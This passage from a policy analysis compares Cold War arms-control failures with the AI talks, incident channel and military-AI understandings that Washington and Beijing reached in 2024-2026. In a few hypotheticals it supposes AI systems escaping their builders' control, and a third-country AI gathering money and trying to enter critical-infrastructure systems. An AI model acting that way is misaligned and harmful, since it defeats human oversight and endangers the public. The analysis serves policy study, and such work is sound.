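Rivals have also failed to agree on how to handle shared dangers, or have agreed and then cheated or withdrawn. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree to give up atomic weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons while it was expanding its own programme. In 2015 China promised not to steal American trade secrets by hacking, and within about three years American officials said it was stealing them again. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow ended one by one, the last in February 2026. The atomic and biological cases most resemble an agreement to halt AI development, the hacking promise a rule on how AI is used, and the nuclear treaties an agreement on the pace of development. The previous section's five questions, about shared fear, parity, checking, cost and earlier contacts, also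 apply to these cases.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and the United Nations had just set up a commission to study international control of atomic energy. An American committee finished a plan in March, with help from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the committee thought inspections would not be enough, so it wanted an international authority to own the world's raw material for bombs and carry out every dangerous activity. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

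President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch made the proposal tougher, and the version he unveiled on 14 June threatened violators with swift punishment that no country could veto in the Security Council. Its first step was a survey of Soviet resources. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would cut its own stockpile in stages, each only after the matching stage of international control had taken effect.

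Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. According to OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, he wanted to consider how to check compliance only after that. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

The American and Soviet plans for international control of atomic energy in 1946 each asked the other side to take the first risk. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that Moscow could bargain only with what Washington didn't know about its scientific progress and its uranium. Baruch wanted Moscow to reveal both before Washington decided whether to continue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Moscow would gain 10 from full international control and nothing from refusing, but would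 lose 20 if it revealed its secrets and Washington then abandoned the plan. Moscow should then have accepted only if it thought Washington was more than two-thirds likely to finish the process. Smaller exchanges would have lowered that threshold to about 17% if Moscow could never lose more than 2 before it noticed a breach. But because only the United States had bombs, it was hard to find early exchanges that required equal sacrifices from both sides.

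The veto over punishing violations hardly mattered, though much of the public argument was about it. If a country broke the treaty by building bombs, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council decided. In December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect.

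Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call its failure "overdetermined" because it had several strong causes. Washington wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army, and many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it where to attack the Soviet programme. In August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash effort to build a bomb, and he does not seem to have feared an arms race.

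Soviet documents suggest slightly more flexibility, but not much more hope of an agreement. In November 1946 Stalin approved adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet position. The historian David Holloway warns in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that this doesn't mean Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

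The United States and the Soviet Union kept working on atomic bombs throughout the talks. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. While the United States still had a monopoly, several American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet programme, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, wanted Washington to threaten war.

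### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, before any treaty existed. Britain had proposed an international ban a few months earlier, but the Soviet Union opposed it until 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, explains that the United States and the Soviet Union removed the British draft's ban on biological weapons research and its provision for on-site inspections when they settled the final text. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975.

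The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of its plants were ready for a major war, and together they could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

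Much of this work looked civilian. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes institutes that worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian pharmaceutical complex. The same fermenters and freeze-dryers can make vaccines or weapons, so outsiders could learn little from seeing the buildings.

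The first strong hint that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after the director of a major research facility defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty came into force.

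After the programme was exposed, American and British leaders and officials raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times in 1990 and 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, and that September Russia agreed to give the Americans and British access to its military laboratories. Talks on how to arrange this had collapsed by 1996, and Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

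The Soviet government may have believed that the United States was cheating too. The US government had fed Soviet intelligence false hints of a secret American programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, says this may have reinforced an existing Soviet suspicion. Leitenberg himself concluded in 2014, based on interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, that the hints did not affect the decision to violate the treaty.

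The United States had given up biological weapons for its own reasons and did not resume making them when it learned of the Soviet breach, so the Soviet Union could cheat without provoking a new American programme. It gained less from cheating than the size of its programme suggests, because its biological weapons could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska and the United States still had its nuclear deterrent. A secret lead in AI could be much more useful, and waiting 14 years for a defector to reveal it would be far too long.

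### The promise on commercial hacking, 2015

On 25 September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to help its own companies. They also agreed to hold regular ministerial talks on cybercrime and set up a hotline. Earlier that year American officials had discovered that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had taken the personal records of about 22 million people from the federal personnel office. The new promise would not have forbidden this, because it did not cover ordinary espionage.

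The hacking did fall. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported on 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state, and found that their break-ins had dropped by about 90% in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so the promise can't have caused all of it. There are several other explanations:

- American pressure. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in August 2015 the White House let it be known that it was preparing sanctions. FireEye saw the sharpest fall in the summer before the summit.
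- Changes in China. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which made it riskier for officers to hack for private clients.
- Better concealment. Hackers may have chosen fewer targets and hidden their work more carefully. FireEye could count only the intrusions that it detected.

The improvement probably came mostly from American pressure and Xi's reforms, with the promise giving Beijing a dignified way to accept Washington's demands. But the improvement didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month, the Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with hacking dozens of companies. It dated parts of their campaign to 2014, which suggests that some of the theft had never stopped. Beijing denied the accusations.

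By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less reason to keep a promise it had made partly to avoid economic penalties. The US government had always feared theft, while the Chinese government feared sanctions. US officials could often detect a break-in, but it was harder to prove who had ordered it and whether a company had received what was stolen.

### The end of US-Russian arms control

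The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow ended, even though they had much better foundations than a US-China agreement on AI would have. Washington and Moscow both feared nuclear war, had roughly equal numbers of long-range weapons, could count each other's missiles by satellite, and had decades of negotiating experience.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because he wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, an agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. No rapid arms race followed, and Bush and Vladimir Putin had just signed another treaty to reduce their countries' deployed warheads. But in 2018 Putin cited the withdrawal as a reason for developing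 new nuclear weapons that could evade missile defences.

Cheating also ended the 1987 treaty that banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The Washington Times (2020) reports that Russia secretly built and deployed a banned missile, the SSC-8, and that the Trump administration announced in 2019 that the United States would withdraw from the treaty. American officials also complained that China had never joined and could build as many such missiles as it liked.

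That left New START, a 2010 treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2021 the two countries extended the treaty for five years. The State Department still certified then that Russia was complying, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

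Nothing binding has replaced New START. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if Washington did the same. Kommersant, a Russian newspaper, reported in August that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no talks were under way. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. But Christopher Yeaw, the US official responsible for arms control, said he knew of no agreement to keep observing the limits, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia to Continue Compliance* (2026).

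On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that it set no timetable. The meeting may still matter, because China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the other two make deep cuts, and Xi did not repeat that condition in his published remarks. By Trump's account, though, China still wants the United States to go first, as the country with fewer weapons did in 1946. He said China would stop building nuclear weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, which he called "a hard thing for me".

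Disputes over Ukraine and Taiwan have interrupted nuclear talks. The United States ended its strategic dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and China, citing American arms sales to Taiwan, did not continue the talks it had held with the United States in November 2023. Such disputes seriously threaten any long-term agreement. If an agreement has a 5% chance each year of ending over an unrelated dispute, it has only about a 60% chance of lasting ten years.

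### The cases compared

| Case | Same fear? | Near parity? | Could each side check by itself? | Cost of restraint | Earlier contacts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worked** | | | | | |
| Hotline | Yes | Not needed | Nothing to check | Almost none | Yes |
| Test ban | Yes | Partly | Yes | Low | Yes |
| Incidents at Sea | Yes | No | Yes | Low | Few |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Moderate | Some |
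| Advice on weapon locks | Yes | No | Little need | Very low | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | No | Partly | Low | Yes |
| **Failed or broken** | | | | | |
| Baruch Plan | No | No | No | Very high | Wartime allies |
| Biological weapons ban | Only weakly | No, the US had disarmed | No | Low for the US, high for Moscow | Yes |
| Promise on hacking | No | No | Partly | Low for the US, higher for China | Some |
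| US-Russian treaties since 2002 | Yes | Yes, but not with China | Mostly | Rising | Many until 2022 |

The successes differ fairly consistently from the failures in how much the parties had to give up and whether they could check each other's compliance. Parity is a poor guide, since several of the successes were between unequal parties. The US-Russian treaties met most of the favourable conditions and ended anyway, and the ABM Treaty belongs in both halves of the table because it worked for 30 years before the United States withdrew. So conditions that help rivals reach an agreement may not be enough to preserve it. These judgements also rest on a few cases whose outcomes were already known, which makes it easy to conclude that the parties to the successful agreements gave up little.

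A warning line on AI most resembles the hotline. An exchange of safety knowledge resembles the advice on weapon locks, which the United States refused to give China in the 1990s. Rules on use vary in how easily a breach can be proved. The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked because crews could see a breach, whereas breaches of a rule against certain AI-assisted cyberattacks would be hard to prove, as they were with the 2015 promise. James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls the idea of one such rule, an international agreement to control the use of AI to make biological weapons, "disconnected from reality".

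An agreement to pace AI development would at best resemble SALT I, if the two countries were close enough in AI capability and could count something that mattered. The later history of US-Russian treaties suggests that the agreement could still fail if a third country caught up or if the two sides fell out over Taiwan.

A halt to AI development looks more like the agreements that failed than those that held. As under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the leader would give up an advantage while the follower opened secret facilities to a stronger rival. As with biological weapons, some of the banned research would be hard to tell from permitted work. For Stalin, inspections were a military risk because inspectors could have found targets for American bombers. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, understates this risk when it treats the Baruch Plan as a lesson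 in how countries resist giving up sovereignty and calls that loss largely symbolic in arms control. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be much more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. That is a reason to try limits on the largest training runs before attempting a complete ban.

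### Where the comparisons break down

AI is harder to control than these weapons in some ways. Private companies lead its development, whereas governments owned the early nuclear programmes. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, while the strategic value of AI has no obvious limit. No event has yet shown everyone the danger of AI as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. *Why AGI is not like climate change* points out that a country that lost the race to superintelligence might have no way to strike back. There is also less time to negotiate. The 1946 talks took about six months from Baruch's speech to the final vote, roughly the length of the current American lead in AI.

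Other differences make an agreement on AI look more hopeful. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons in 1946, but China is close behind in AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe think a balanced bargain might have been easier to find in 1946 if power had been equal. The largest data centres are also much easier to see than a biological laboratory. In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought the great powers knew more about each other and had less directly opposed interests than the superpowers of 1946. Their claim about interests is harder to believe after several years of chip controls.

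The difference between AI and atomic bombs that most favours cooperation is that losing control of an AI would threaten the country that built it. Atomic bombs in storage mainly endanger other people, so each superpower could feel safer with more of them. A government that expected its own AI to escape would have a reason to stop even if it completely distrusted its rival.

In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet biological weapons facility in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of Soviet citizens. The government lied about the accident and continued the programme, which suggests that danger to a country's own people is not a reliable incentive to stop. The leak threatened the government much less than an AI that nobody can control would, so the leaders in Moscow could treat the deaths as an acceptable loss. Leaders might make the same choice about AI if they thought a loss of control would be equally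 limited, or if they blamed the last incident on careless engineers.

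## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a warning line for AI accidents. Two years earlier they had agreed that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials also report a wider understanding on military AI. None of this is a treaty, and none of it slows AI development in either country.

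### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open government talks on AI. Officials met only once under Biden, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. The meeting produced no joint statement or commitments.

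The leaders went a little further in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment concerns how AI is used, and it required neither side to give up much. The United States had already declared in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions, and Xi seems unlikely to want to hand them to a machine.

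The Lima statement did not define human control. Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles and recommends a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide approves it. A human has made the decision, but the system's report and recommendation may have determined it. Neither government promised to keep AI out of its warning systems, and they set up no procedure for discussing such cases.

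### From Beijing to New York, 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to launch talks between their governments. These would be the first on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected discussions within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful AI models from non-state actors, such as criminal or terrorist groups. Trump said the leaders had also discussed "guardrails".

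Such a protocol would suit both governments in one way, since neither wants terrorists to have powerful AI. But it would probably burden China more, since many Chinese companies release their models openly and nobody can recall a model once it is released. A serious protocol might require Beijing to stop these companies from openly releasing their best models.

The talks began about four months after the summit instead of one or two, and by then Washington was concentrating on an easier goal, a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent proposed it to the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. In ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), he says he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua said only that the two men had discussed AI issues. *The US has proposed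 an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later called this meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The AI talks had therefore moved from the diplomats and security officials who met in Geneva to the officials who negotiate tariffs. Bessent and He meet often and have direct access to their presidents, which should help. But a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks too, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

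### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). On the 24th, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to a Bloomberg report in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). At the White House that day, Xi urged safeguards and wanted AI to stay "under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

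The White House published a fact sheet on the results late on 25 September, and the Chinese State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
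| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning line | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

The obligations are the same in both versions. Each government has to exchange views again by or during November and help set up a channel. Neither has to share any particular information or change how its companies develop AI.

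The names differ partly because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Neither the State Council nor Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) used the term. Either China had not agreed to it, or China had agreed and ignored the agreement the next day. Neither possibility is serious, but the discrepancy is a reason for caution about other agreements known only from American accounts.

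The American term could also cause confusion about what to report. An official who took "SI incident" literally might report only accidents with AI far beyond human ability, and so report nothing today, while one who knew that SI simply means AI might report a faulty chatbot. The two governments can avoid this by listing the kinds of incident they mean.

Washington and Beijing also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). It is unclear whether they would use the military channel or the AI safety channel if an AI system caused a military accident.

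### The November meetings

Bessent gave the fullest account of Washington's plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology". This would be sharing safety knowledge, the second of the five kinds of cooperation, but so far it is an American expectation. Xinhua's report on the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), describes a dialogue that the two countries were still establishing.

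Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" on AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports him saying that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant. Without a definition, the agreement commits neither country to anything specific. Trump said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation that tried to control and suppress the technology, which suggests he had only light limits in mind.

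Bessent made a more specific claim the next day. In an interview with CNBC, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He described the agreement in different ways:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
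- No "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

The first version is far stricter than the others. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a human would be too slow. A rule about any military decision would arguably forbid automatic fire, while a rule about major operations would not. Both navies would presumably want to keep these guns, so the presidents more likely meant one of the weaker versions.

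"Involved" is a weaker word than "control", the word used in 2024. A general who approves a list of a thousand targets in an hour is involved but has hardly judged each one. The Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012, so the agreement as Bessent describes it would add little to what American forces must already do.

Xi may well have agreed, since he has often called for human control of AI. But the evidence that he did is an American official's television interview. In 2024, by contrast, both governments put their agreement in writing. A written sentence that matches in English and Chinese would give officers on each side something to refer to.

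Public reports don't make clear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November. Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so Washington may count the leaders' conversation there as a session. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne's report mentions tariff cuts and the trade truce as business for that meeting, but not AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks both sides may prefer to start with easier subjects, such as farm trade.

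### What is missing from the incident channel

The 1963 hotline agreement named the cities the cable would pass through and settled who would supply the machines. The public texts on the AI channel are much less specific. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly if something serious goes wrong with one of its models, but notes that no public statement explains who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what would count as an incident and what each side would have to tell the other.

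Two hypothetical cases from a 2024 Lawfare article show why the definition matters. In one, an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants Beijing to know that whatever the drone does next is unintended. This fits Bessent's description if a drone's software counts as a model. In the other, an AI built in a third country starts gathering money on the stock markets and trying to enter systems connected to critical infrastructure. China notices first, and the two powers may have only minutes to respond. But the AI is neither American nor Chinese, so on a narrow reading neither government would have to report it.

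A hotline needs staff who will answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. A duty officer who can receive a technical message at night without needing a political leader's permission might avoid this problem. The officer would also need a contact who could act on the message, such as one at a laboratory that could switch a system off.

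Even with a well-designed channel, governments would not send every warning, because reporting an accident is embarrassing and may reveal secrets. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company by mistake, and Washington would lose 100 points if Beijing took the intrusion for an attack. If Washington says nothing, there is a chance d that Beijing notices and, if it does, a 40% chance that it suspects an attack, so Washington's expected loss is 40d. If Washington sends a warning, Beijing certainly knows, but the chance that it suspects an attack falls to 10%. Adding 5 points for embarrassment brings the expected loss to 15. Washington therefore does better to send the warning only if d is above 37.5%.

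With these invented numbers, governments would report accidents that the other side was fairly likely to discover anyway and hide the rest. The channel could still serve its main purpose of preventing a dangerous misunderstanding, but it would do much less for the transparency Bessent mentioned in September. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing depends on each side seeing how fast the other is advancing, and an accident report reveals that only by chance.

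In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue modelled partly on the maritime talks the two countries' militaries have held since 1998. They find that such dialogues can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see practical or strategic value in taking part. The September agreement only partly meets these criteria. Both governments seem to see some value in it, but they set a date for only one further exchange, and "risks and benefits" covers almost everything about AI.

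The maritime precedent is also less reassuring because China cancelled those talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. If an AI channel closed in the same way during a crisis over Taiwan, the two governments would be without it when an accident was most likely to be mistaken for an attack. They could agree in advance to keep the warning line open even if they suspend the wider dialogue.

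### What rivals can safely work on together

If the dialogue goes beyond warnings, officials will have to decide which technical subjects are safe to discuss. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall and colleagues, April 2025) considers whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. It concludes that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

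Verification does well on the first two questions because a method that confirms how a data centre is being used does little to make a model more capable, and its designers try to make it reveal as little as possible. A country is also more likely to trust a verification device that its own engineers helped design. One side could still hide a weakness in a jointly designed device, so each would need to test it independently.

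A shared protocol is a procedure, such as the steps for reporting an accident or the order in which a company tests a new model. Two governments can agree that developers must test whether a model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, without exchanging the test questions or the model's answers. The questions are more sensitive than the protocol because, like tests for cyberattacks, they could help train a model to do what they test for.

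By this standard, most of what Bessent described in November is fairly safe. The incident channel is a shared protocol, and best practices for testing can be too if the officials stick to procedures. His list does not include verification, the other subject that Bucknall and colleagues favour and the only one that would prepare for a limit on development. Joint work on verification would not commit Washington to such a limit, but Trump might see it as a first step towards one, and Beijing might see it as a way to inspect Chinese data centres.

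### How the forecasts have fared

The United States and China have been able to agree on some things about AI, and few serious pessimists predicted that they could agree on nothing. Neither the talks nor the channel contradicts Aschenbrenner's forecast, which was about a treaty restraining superintelligence, or Ferguson's, which was about arms control.

De la Bruyère and Picarsic predicted that Beijing would pretend to cooperate in exchange for easier access to American technology. So far China has joined the talks without getting that access. Washington left chip controls out of the discussion in September and tightened them in November, and Xi still received Trump three days later. This is some evidence that Beijing sees value in the talks themselves, but China may also expect concessions later or care more about tariffs at the moment. De la Bruyère and Picarsic also predicted that China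 would break its agreements, but it has not yet promised anything that it could clearly break.

The agreements provide almost no evidence about whether the United States and China are in a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt. Both governments now describe AI risk as a reason to talk, and those who think shared danger makes restraint rational can cite this. But even two governments that fully intend to race would prefer not to start a war by accident, so a warning line is worth having in either game.

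The record fits Jervis's advice to divide a large bargain into small ones. The two countries have moved somewhat since 2024, from a single meeting to a planned channel and from nuclear weapons to military AI in general. But small steps do not always lead to larger ones. The 1963 test ban reduced public pressure for a complete ban, and an AI hotline could similarly let both presidents say they had dealt with the problem.

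A step with some downside for the government taking it would be more informative. Beijing could restrict the open release of a powerful Chinese model, or Washington could report a serious accident at an American laboratory before China found out. Even publishing a list of reportable incidents would be a modest advance, because each government could then check whether the other was following it.
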